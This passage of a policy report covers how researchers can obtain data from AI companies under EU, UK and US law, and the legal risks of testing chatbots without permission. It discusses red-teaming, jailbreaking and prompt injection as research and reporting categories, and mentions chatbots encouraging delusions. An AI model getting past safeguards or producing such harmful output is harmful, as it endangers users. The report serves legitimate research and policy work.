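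The necessity condition is meant to stop researchers from requesting data broadly in the hope of finding something. Applicants must describe the data they want, explain why their project needs it, and keep to the project that the coordinator approves. But it is hard to describe data that nobody outside the company has seen. AlgorithmWatch, for instance, cannot know whether Google measures how long people spend reading an Overview. Google might truthfully answer a request for those measurements by saying it has none. If AlgorithmWatch instead asked for everything Google recorded about Overviews, the regulator could reject the request as too broad.

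The delegated act tries to solve this by making each company publish a data catalogue describing the data researchers can request. Researchers may also request data that is not in the catalogue. In September 2026 Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. She pointed researchers to the work of Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, who has mapped the kinds of data that platforms hold internally. GESIS was preparing a service to monitor the catalogues.

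Better catalogues would help both sides. If Google published the names and definitions of the variables it records about Overviews, without the values, AlgorithmWatch could ask for five of them instead of everything. Companies must give vetted researchers this kind of documentation, but only after approval, too late to help with the application. Some definitions might reveal secrets, and the delegated act lets companies consider that when writing their catalogues.

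An approved team still may not show the data to a journal's peer reviewers or to researchers outside the team. It must apply again to add a member or to use the same data in a new project. Researchers who want to compare two services must submit a separate application for each. These rules protect users, but they also make errors harder to find. Another team that doubted the results would have to apply for the data itself.

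### Does the designation cover all of ChatGPT?

The Commission could already apply the DSA to AI features inside other large services, such as AI Overviews in Google Search, before it designated ChatGPT. In January 2026, it opened an investigation of X that included the platform's chatbot, Grok. ChatGPT is the first stand-alone generative AI service to face the DSA's strictest rules. Researchers still have no right under Article 40 to records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

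The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation and up from 120.4 million in the six months to the end of September 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that the earlier figure excluded people who used ChatGPT without searching the web, so the total number of users is presumably higher.

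The European Commission's notice, republished as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI four months from notification to meet its new duties, "i.e. by January 2027". In early December 2026, OpenAI therefore did not yet have to answer reasoned requests. Press reports gave earlier dates. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, which is only three months after the designation, and PPC Land gave the end of December.

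It is less clear which conversations the designation covers. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether sodium bromide is a safe substitute for table salt, as the man in the bromide case may have done. The exchange falls within the search function if ChatGPT searches the web before it answers, but it may not be covered if ChatGPT answers from what it learned in training.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation narrowly, as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversations. The Commission has divided services this way before. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, and WhatsApp because of its public Channels. The DSA also defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. That hardly describes a conversation about a user's personal problems.

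Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the technology law consultancy AWO, see a case for the broader view. OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and its "related systems", and they argue that ordinary chat could be one of these. The Commission's notice gives this view some support. It calls ChatGPT as a whole a "hybrid service" and says that the Commission can investigate related systems "where applicable", but it does not say whether chat is one.

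The comparison with Snapchat is weaker than it looks, because Snapchat's users watch public videos in one part of the app and write to their friends in another, while ChatGPT's users type everything into the same box. The same model can answer with or without a search, and one conversation can contain both kinds of answer. Studying the risks of the search function would be difficult without examining the model that generates its answers. That supports treating the model as a related system, but it does not necessarily give researchers access to all conversations that use the model.

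Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that researchers could ask about a model's training data and design even if a narrow ruling left ordinary chat outside the law, because both affect the answers the model gives after a search. This would help someone studying which news sites ChatGPT cites more than someone studying people who confide in it for hours without needing a web page.

The Commission or the courts will have to settle the question. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the classification defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the authorities apply it, because ChatGPT works differently from a traditional search engine. OpenAI could also challenge the designation, though other companies have had little success so far. The EU's General Court has rejected challenges by Amazon, Zalando (in 2025) and Stripchat (in October 2026). Amazon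 and Zalando have appealed.

### What a first request to OpenAI could ask for

Under the broad view, a vetted team could ask for the sample size, definitions and error rates missing from OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning. The team would not need any conversations, so it would avoid most of the data protection problems that make other applications difficult. Mental well-being is on the list of systemic risks, and the team could explain why it needed each item.

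Under the narrow view, the Irish regulator might refuse the same request because most of those conversations probably involve no web search. A team could reduce that risk by asking only about conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, but it would learn little about ChatGPT's users in general.

If a team applied on 4 January 2027 and the regulator kept to its limit of 80 working days, a reasoned request could reach OpenAI around the end of April. If OpenAI asked for changes and then for mediation, and each step took as long as the rules normally allow, the researchers would wait until about early September. OpenAI might have replaced the model by then, so the application would need to name the versions and dates the team wanted to study.

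## What do other laws offer researchers?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is unusual because it gives researchers themselves access to company data. Most other laws on AI require companies either to give information to a regulator, which may have to keep it secret, or to publish it, in which case researchers see only what the public sees. Several recent American laws and bills also involve private auditors, who examine a company's safety work, usually at the company's expense.

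The disclosure laws now in force mostly concern catastrophes and require companies to publish very little about their users. Even if OpenAI told a regulator exactly how it estimated suicidal planning among its users, a university team could not check the estimate unless the regulator shared the details.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives the European Commission strong powers over general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from a company. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the documents do not settle whether the company is obeying the law, or to investigate a possible large-scale risk. It can ask for source code and for access through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies' duties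 for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It also takes advice from a scientific panel, for which it sought 60 members in 2025. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work.

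Suppose a university team finds that a popular model gives unusually good help with cyberattacks. The team could take its evidence to the panel. If the panel issued an alert, the Commission might evaluate the model and appoint experts who could see far more of it than the team did. But the team would have no right to the results, because the Commission and its experts must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Even if the Commission appointed a member of the team, that person would work on the Commission's question and could not take the data back to the university.

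The code of practice that accompanies the act offers universities more. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators assess each of their most advanced models before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also promise to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access, after release, to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. An outside team would need that version to repeat the British institute's hacking tests.

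The code also limits a company's control over what these evaluators publish. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. However, each company writes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so a university team can apply but has no right to be accepted. Evaluators get access to models but not to users' conversations. The code concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A team studying political persuasion might fit under manipulation, but one studying bad medical advice probably would not.

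The AI Act also requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, including the main datasets and the websites from which they copied the most. Researchers could use the summary to see whether a model was trained on a particular forum, but they could not search the data itself for hateful or abusive material, which others have done with public datasets.

The Commission proposed changes to the act in November 2025, mainly to delay its rules on high-risk uses of AI and to give the Commission's AI Office more of the supervision. The proposal did not give researchers a right of access.

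### Britain's unused power

A British law could lead to something much closer to Article 40. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the Online Safety Act, the country's main law on harmful online content, so that ministers can make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. Until they do, researchers have no new right. The regulations would have to settle who may apply, what they may ask for, who decides, and what happens to a company that refuses.

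Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, set out three options for researchers' access to data in July 2025. The government could clarify existing law, so that companies and researchers know what they may already share. It could place new duties on companies and have a regulator enforce them. Or it could set up an independent intermediary between companies and researchers. In one version, the intermediary would vet researchers and send companies formal notices, much as a Digital Services Coordinator does in the EU. In another, it would hold the data itself.

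Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded research programme, set up an expert group, the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, which spent a year studying how such access could work and published its final report on 9 September 2026. According to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026), the report recommends clearer guidance on web scraping (collecting public pages automatically), a more standard way for people to donate their data, and an intermediary created by law. The Taskforce also wants platforms to keep offering APIs, especially for research that needs real-time data.

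In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026), the report's lead author, explains how the Taskforce expects the three routes to develop. Guidance on scraping could come soon, followed by a statutory safe harbour for researchers who scrape in the public interest. Data donation now relies mostly on people sending copies of old records, but users could eventually authorise a continuous flow of data to a study. The intermediary would take longest, because the government must first decide how to govern, fund and design it.

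The report is about social media, and its proposals vary widely in how much they would help researchers who study chatbots. Scraping would add little to the study of private conversations. Making data donation simpler would help considerably, because it might bring in far more people than the 19 whose chats Moore and colleagues studied. Only the intermediary could give researchers the company's own records.

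It is also uncertain whether regulations would cover chatbots. The Online Safety Act applies mainly to search services and to services where users can see one another's content. Ofcom said in November 2024 that a chatbot can fall under the act if it searches several websites or databases, or if users can share what they make with it. On that reading, the act would probably cover a ChatGPT answer based on a web search, but perhaps not a long private conversation that involves no search. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine raises almost the same problem in the EU. In February 2026 the British government said it would bring all chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content, but that alone would not require their makers to share data with researchers.

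Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026.

### Bills in the US Congress

US senators first introduced a proposal similar to Article 40, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, in December 2022. Under the 2023 version, researchers at universities and non-profits would submit their projects to the National Science Foundation. If the foundation approved a project, the platform would have to provide the data, under privacy and security rules set by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Boutopoulou notes that senators from both parties have since reintroduced the bill, but Congress has not passed it. The 2023 version covered large services on which people mainly view content from other users, so it would not have given researchers data from chatbots that people use in private.

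The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), introduced in the House of Representatives in March 2026, would give researchers no special access. The FTC would decide what the makers of the largest AI models must tell the public about their training data and algorithms. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) notes that the bill exempts fully open-source models from these rules.

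Don Beyer, the Democrat who leads the bill with one colleague from each party, wants the public to know something about how companies train and test their models, but does not want companies to give away their "secret sauce", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). Supporters include Mental Health America, a non-profit, and SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, objects that the bill would create new grounds for suing AI companies. He may well be right, since authors and artists who suspect a company used their work without permission would read the disclosures too. That risk would be smaller if a law gave the same information only to vetted researchers, under a duty of confidentiality, rather than to the public.

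Another bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners use subpoenas, which are formal legal demands, to find out whether a developer trained a model on their work. It would not give this power to researchers looking for abusive material in the same data.

The People-First Chatbot Act, as Steptoe describes it, would require companies that keep chat logs to let users see them, which would make it easier for users to donate them to researchers. Companies would also have to delete logs when users asked, and could not normally keep any for more than five years. Those limits would protect privacy but leave researchers less to study if they later gained access to company records.

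The bills on incident reporting would send the reports to the government. The AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain events involving models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. The department would also have its own reporting duties. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act. That department would have to report confirmed incidents to Congress. Researchers might learn something from the reports if they became public, but Steptoe's summaries of the bills mention no right to the underlying records.

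The more ambitious bills rely on inspectors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which combined incident reports with independent audits. The bill would have required the largest developers to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess, at least every six months, how well they were controlling catastrophic risks. It would also have stopped states from adding certain transparency duties.

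By early December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and other members of Congress had proposed two stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave the testing to verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

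The government could learn far more about AI models under any of these bills. University researchers would benefit only if the government or the inspectors published what they learned, or if the inspectors hired the researchers.

None of these bills has become law. Steptoe's list, last updated on 3 August, shows that H.R. 8094, both incident reporting bills and the original FRONTIER Act had not advanced beyond introduction. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by the time it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

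The White House has moved faster on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### State laws on disclosure and incidents

Several American states already require disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It makes major AI companies publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). A large developer must explain how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and follow its published plan. When it releases a new advanced model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Researchers can therefore compare companies' promises, but they usually cannot check whether a company carried out the tests as it described them.

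Companies must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so researchers can't use it to obtain them. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that combines the reports and removes identifying details. The summary may show whether incidents are becoming more common without giving researchers enough detail to study any of them.

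SB 53's definition of an incident excludes most of the harms that chatbot researchers study. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Other reportable events include deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model. The bromide poisoning would not qualify, and neither would ChatGPT conversations that show signs of suicidal planning, however many there are, because each is a separate event.

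SB 53's protection for employees would not normally help researchers obtain documents. It covers people who report dangers to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. An employee who gave internal test results to a professor would need to rely on another law for protection.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California and defines catastrophic risk the same way.

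Both developers and members of the public will be able to report incidents to the New York office. A report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. A university team that discovered an incident could therefore file a report, but doing so would not give it access to the company's evidence. IRMI, an insurance information company, notes that individuals also cannot sue under the act.

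### State laws on auditors

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits don't become compulsory until 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the audits apply to companies that develop advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

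California chose to regulate AI auditors without requiring companies to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations. In August, the legislature removed plans for a state commission on AI safety and minimum safety standards from the bill, and made clear that audits would be optional. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed those changes but still thought it was too early for California to have its own system.

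Universities and non-profits can serve as auditors under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). They may accept payment at market rates from a company they assess, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. This could give some academics access to a company's internal systems, but only if the company hired them. They would also be assessing the company's compliance rather than studying a question of their own choosing, so their work would not be fully independent research.

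The public would not necessarily learn what the auditors found. Each verification organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance, but SB 813 does not require the report to include findings about particular companies. The organisation may also black out details to protect trade secrets or security, though it must describe and justify what it removed.

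The other new California law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. The law will then bar unregistered people from doing the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). If AB 1405 uses SB 813's definition, these are audits of a company's compliance with state law, done on behalf of someone else, so an ordinary academic study of a chatbot should not require registration. Registered auditors must give their reports to the companies they audit, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

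### Where the laws stood in December 2026

| Law or bill | Who gets what | Who may apply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission gets documents and access to models; the public gets summaries of training data | Experts can seek appointment by the Commission | In force |
| EU code of practice | Chosen evaluators get access to models | Evaluators who meet the company's criteria | In force for companies that signed |
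| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Researchers could get information from online services | Regulations would decide | Power in force, apparently unused |
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (US) | Researchers would get platform data | University and non-profit researchers, in the 2023 version | Bill |
| H.R. 8094 (US) | The public would get information on training data and algorithms | No application needed | Bill |
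| H.R. 9477 and H.R. 9917 (US) | Federal departments would get incident reports | No route for researchers | Bills |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts (US) | Verification organisations would assess advanced models | Organisations that meet federal requirements | Bills |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Government evaluators would test models inside companies | No route for researchers | Discussion draft |
| SB 53 (California) | The public gets safety frameworks; the state gets incident reports | No application needed for published documents | In force |
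| RAISE Act (New York) | The public gets safety frameworks; the state gets incident reports | No application needed for published documents | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Auditors check large developers' compliance | Auditors whom the company hires | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Auditors see what the company shows them | Auditors, including universities and non-profits | Signed; criteria due by 2028, register by 2029 |

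## What can researchers do without the company's permission?

Researchers have so far obtained little data from AI companies through legal means, so outside teams still depend on methods that need no permission. They can pose as users, run tests through the programming interfaces (APIs) that companies sell, collect AI output that appears in public, or ask users to share their own records. The company may still object, and some of these methods carry legal risk.

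### Test accounts

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot answers questions about extreme dieting differently when the user seems to be 14. The team opens pairs of accounts that differ only in stated age and sends the same messages from each. People who don't know which account is which then grade the replies. This tests the whole product as people use it, which a researcher can't do with downloaded weights.

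Chatbots seldom give the same answer twice, so the team has to repeat its messages many times. If a share p₁ of replies to one group is harmful and a share p₂ of replies to the other, the number of replies needed from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To distinguish a 10% rate from a 15% rate, the team needs about 680 replies per group, and more if replies to the same message resemble one another. Volunteers could type that many messages by hand. But covering ten ages in five languages would take about 34,000 replies, which would in practice require automation, and companies' terms often forbid it.

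The model may also change during the study. If the team tests all its teenage accounts first and the company then updates the model, the adult accounts will get different answers for reasons unrelated to age. Testing both accounts in a pair at the same time avoids this. But if an update cuts harmful replies from 12% to 4% halfway through the study, the team's average will be 8%, which is not the correct rate for either version.

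A researcher imitating a 14-year-old may get the writing style wrong, and a new test account has no history of late-night conversations for the chatbot to draw on. Even realistic test accounts can't show how many real teenagers ask about extreme dieting.

### Paid interfaces

Companies also sell access to their models through APIs, mostly to programmers who build products on them. A researcher can write a program that sends thousands of questions, often to a specific version of the model, and pay by the amount of text processed. API access works well for comparing models and is how a team would usually run the same test conversations on each new release.

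The results may not apply to the consumer chatbot, which can have different instructions and filters. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* points out that when a closed system refuses a request, outsiders often can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined to answer, or the interface cut off the reply. The cause matters if another company builds a product on the same model without the filter. Companies also retire old versions, so outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on them.

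### Public outputs

Some AI output is public, such as Google's AI Overviews, the replies Grok posts on X, and conversations users share by link. Researchers can scrape these pages regularly. For example, a team could search Google for the same thousand health questions every week and count the Overviews that contradict medical guidelines.

Testing a model on a research team's own questions would give an error rate for those questions, which may be harder or easier than the ones people ask. Conversations that users share publicly are a worse guide to ordinary use, because people tend to share what is funny or alarming. Scraping also misses anything the user or the company deletes before it is collected. In the EU, researchers can instead request public data from the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

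### Donated records

Researchers can ask users to share their private conversations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, normally within a month. It also entitles them to a machine-readable copy of much of the data they have supplied. British law grants similar rights. Several chatbots, including ChatGPT, have an export function that is quicker than a formal request.

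In a careful study, the participant downloads the file and runs a program on their own computer to remove names and other identifying details. They then check what is left and send it to the researchers. The company can't veto this, because the right belongs to the user. A user could also ask for data that the export leaves out, such as a flag that a safety monitor placed on their account, although the company might dispute whether the law covers it.

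Donation gave Moore and colleagues the chat histories of 19 people whom chatbots had reportedly harmed, but it is a poor way to measure how common a harm is. Suppose a share p of all users has had a harmful conversation, and that these users are k times as likely as others to donate. The share among donors will be:

share among donors = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If 1% of users have been harmed and they are five times as likely as other users to donate, perhaps because they want others to know what happened, about 4.8% of donors will be harmed users. If shame makes them half as likely to donate, the figure will be about 0.5%. The researchers can't work out from the donations alone how much being harmed changes a user's likelihood of donating. They could invite a random sample of the public instead of advertising for volunteers, but many would refuse, and harmed users may refuse at a different rate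 from others.

### What researchers risk

The most common risk is losing an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reported in 2024 that its contributors knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most accounts. It repeatedly blocked an artist who was showing that its system could reproduce copyrighted images. It gave no warning, reason or refund, and the suspensions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars. A university group that loses its account may also have to stop unrelated projects.

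Researchers adapt to this threat in ways that are hard to see from outside. The same paper describes colleagues who chose milder subjects, tested text instead of more provocative images, or told only close contacts what they had found. Much of the testing focused on Meta's Llama, partly because a company can't close the account of someone running a downloaded model. These observations come from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so they leave out anyone the risks deterred entirely.

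A company can also sue for breach of its terms. In the United States it might add a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law that allows both lawsuits and prosecutions for using a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are entitled to see information don't break the act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That makes it harder to treat a breach of terms as hacking, but contract law still applies. LinkedIn, for instance, won a contract ruling in 2022 against hiQ, a firm that scraped public profiles, although an appeals court had found that the scraping probably did not break the act.

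AI companies have already accused people who test their products of hacking. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to produce its evidence. The newspaper had lawyers to respond, but a doctoral student facing a similar accusation might drop the project.

The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and the department wrote it with security flaws in mind. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a team that gets a chatbot to discriminate by race has found something harmful, but not necessarily a security flaw.

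### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which include software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and security researchers already have one.

In the review that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption covering research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne and others asked the Office to widen it to other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery. A group of academics also backed it, saying that account requirements, rate limits and filters all obstructed their work. Opponents included an association of app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that the proposal was too broad and that the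 researchers' real problem was the companies' terms.

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, largely accepted the second objection. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she called the research socially important and probably non-infringing, but found that Section 1201 was not what held it back, because the companies control the online services and can close an account whether or not the law grants an exemption. She also thought the methods in question probably did not violate Section 1201. The Librarian adopted her advice in full. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* notes that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, had taken a different view.

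The Copyright Office's reasoning helped researchers more than its decision did. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the finding that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201. A researcher could cite that finding in court, but a judge would not have to follow it, and it does not help against a claim for breach of terms.

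The Register invited researchers to try again if they could show that Section 1201 itself was causing harm. The next review is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must send their evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later. The Office's overview does not list all ten classes, and it is unclear whether any covers AI research. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, so security researchers should keep theirs until October 2030.

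### The case for a safe harbour

If companies' terms are the main obstacle, companies can remove much of it themselves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors, describes the two promises they wanted from companies, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

Under the legal promise, a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms that prohibited the research. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or looking at other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that role for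 themselves in their existing policies, which left researchers to guess how they would judge.

The promise about accounts is harder to design, because a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal when both send the same dangerous requests. The proposal offers two solutions. A university or another trusted body could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company could trace. The university would be responsible for any misuse. Or the company could suspend accounts as it does now but offer a transparent appeal, preferably judged by independent reviewers, and restore the accounts of genuine researchers.

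Longpre and his co-authors argue that the protection would depend on what people did, so fraudsters could not qualify just by calling themselves researchers. Someone who used a model to defraud people, or published a dangerous flaw without warning the company, would have broken the rules and could not claim protection. The company could still act against misuse.

This reply works well for lawsuits, since a court examines someone's conduct after the event. It is less convincing for accounts, where the company has to decide within hours whether to let someone continue. Advance approval largely solves that problem, but it favours people at recognised institutions. The proposal also concedes that companies might pick only a few partners and leave out their critics. The artist whom Midjourney suspended had no university backing. He would have been able to appeal, but would have had no account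 while he waited.

No company can promise immunity from criminal law. In some places, deliberately getting a model to produce certain images is a crime even when the aim is to test its safeguards. Researchers who work on this need governments to give them legal protection.

### Who has adopted any of it?

OpenAI was the first to act, extending its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal. According to the proposal's final version, the scope was still ambiguous. Other companies' protections mostly covered conventional security work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

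HackerOne launched a standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does, and they can advertise this on their HackerOne profiles. CyberScoop named no adopters in its report on the launch, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI chooses the members of its testing network and what they work on. Under its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company.

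Governments have mainly protected security research. Besides the American prosecution policy and copyright exemption, Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 so that good-faith security researchers who meet strict conditions are not punished. The ban on retaliation in the EU's code of practice binds only the companies that signed it, and the British taskforce's safe harbour for scraping is still a proposal. No government appears to have enacted a general safe harbour for research on AI harms.

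### Where to report a flaw

A safe harbour usually requires researchers to report what they find, so it works only if the company accepts the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked the published policies of 264 AI companies. They took the companies from lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched websites and bug bounty platforms, which pay people for reporting flaws. They found that 96 companies (36%) had no public channel for reports and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related flaws.

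Companies that did mention such flaws were much keener to hear about some kinds than others:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Planted instructions that hijack the model (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting past the safeguards (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
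| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

The bounty schemes mostly accept flaws that threaten the company's data or property, and they exclude many that could hurt users. Companies gave practical reasons for the exclusions. Google, for example, explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. A scheme built for fixable software faults is a bad fit for a chatbot that sometimes encourages delusions. But unless the company has another channel, a researcher who documents such behaviour has nowhere to report it.

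Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly recorded incidents involving 47 of the companies. Most incidents concerned harmful content, whereas the policies focused on technical weaknesses. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI contained some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. These figures cover only written policies and don't show how companies treated people who reported flaws. Gartner compiles its lists for business customers, so they probably miss many makers of companion chatbots.

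Researchers who find a channel for reporting a flaw may need several, because one flaw can affect many companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and eight shared reports with other organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

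The team then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025 and built a single form to replace the duplicated work. Someone reporting a problem first answers a few questions about its type, such as whether it has already hurt anyone, and the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory. The software turns the answers into a standard, machine-readable report, which the person can send to several developers and databases at once or download and send themselves.

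Researchers wanted the form to ask as few questions as possible, while developers needed to know the exact model and version, where the user was and how they had accessed the model, since Claude alone is available through a website, an API and other companies' products. The form also warns people about material that is illegal to possess, such as child abuse images. Only one of the 12 existing systems did this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all took part in the consultation. A standard form lets researchers send the same report to all three, but it doesn't require the companies to fix the flaw or reveal how many users it has affected.

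## Can access granted by companies take the place of a legal right?

A company can show outsiders far more than they could find out without its permission, such as unreleased models and training records. Most company research programmes offer much less. By 2025 OpenAI was giving approved researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic ran a similar scheme for safety research, but these credits pay only for black-box access. A few arrangements have given researchers much more access, and they are a better test of whether a legal right is needed.

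### The 2020 election studies

The best-documented precedent comes from social media. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook, now Meta, agreed to work with 17 academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. The academics could help design experiments on the live platforms with users who had consented, whereas in an earlier scheme, Social Science One, the company had released a protected dataset.

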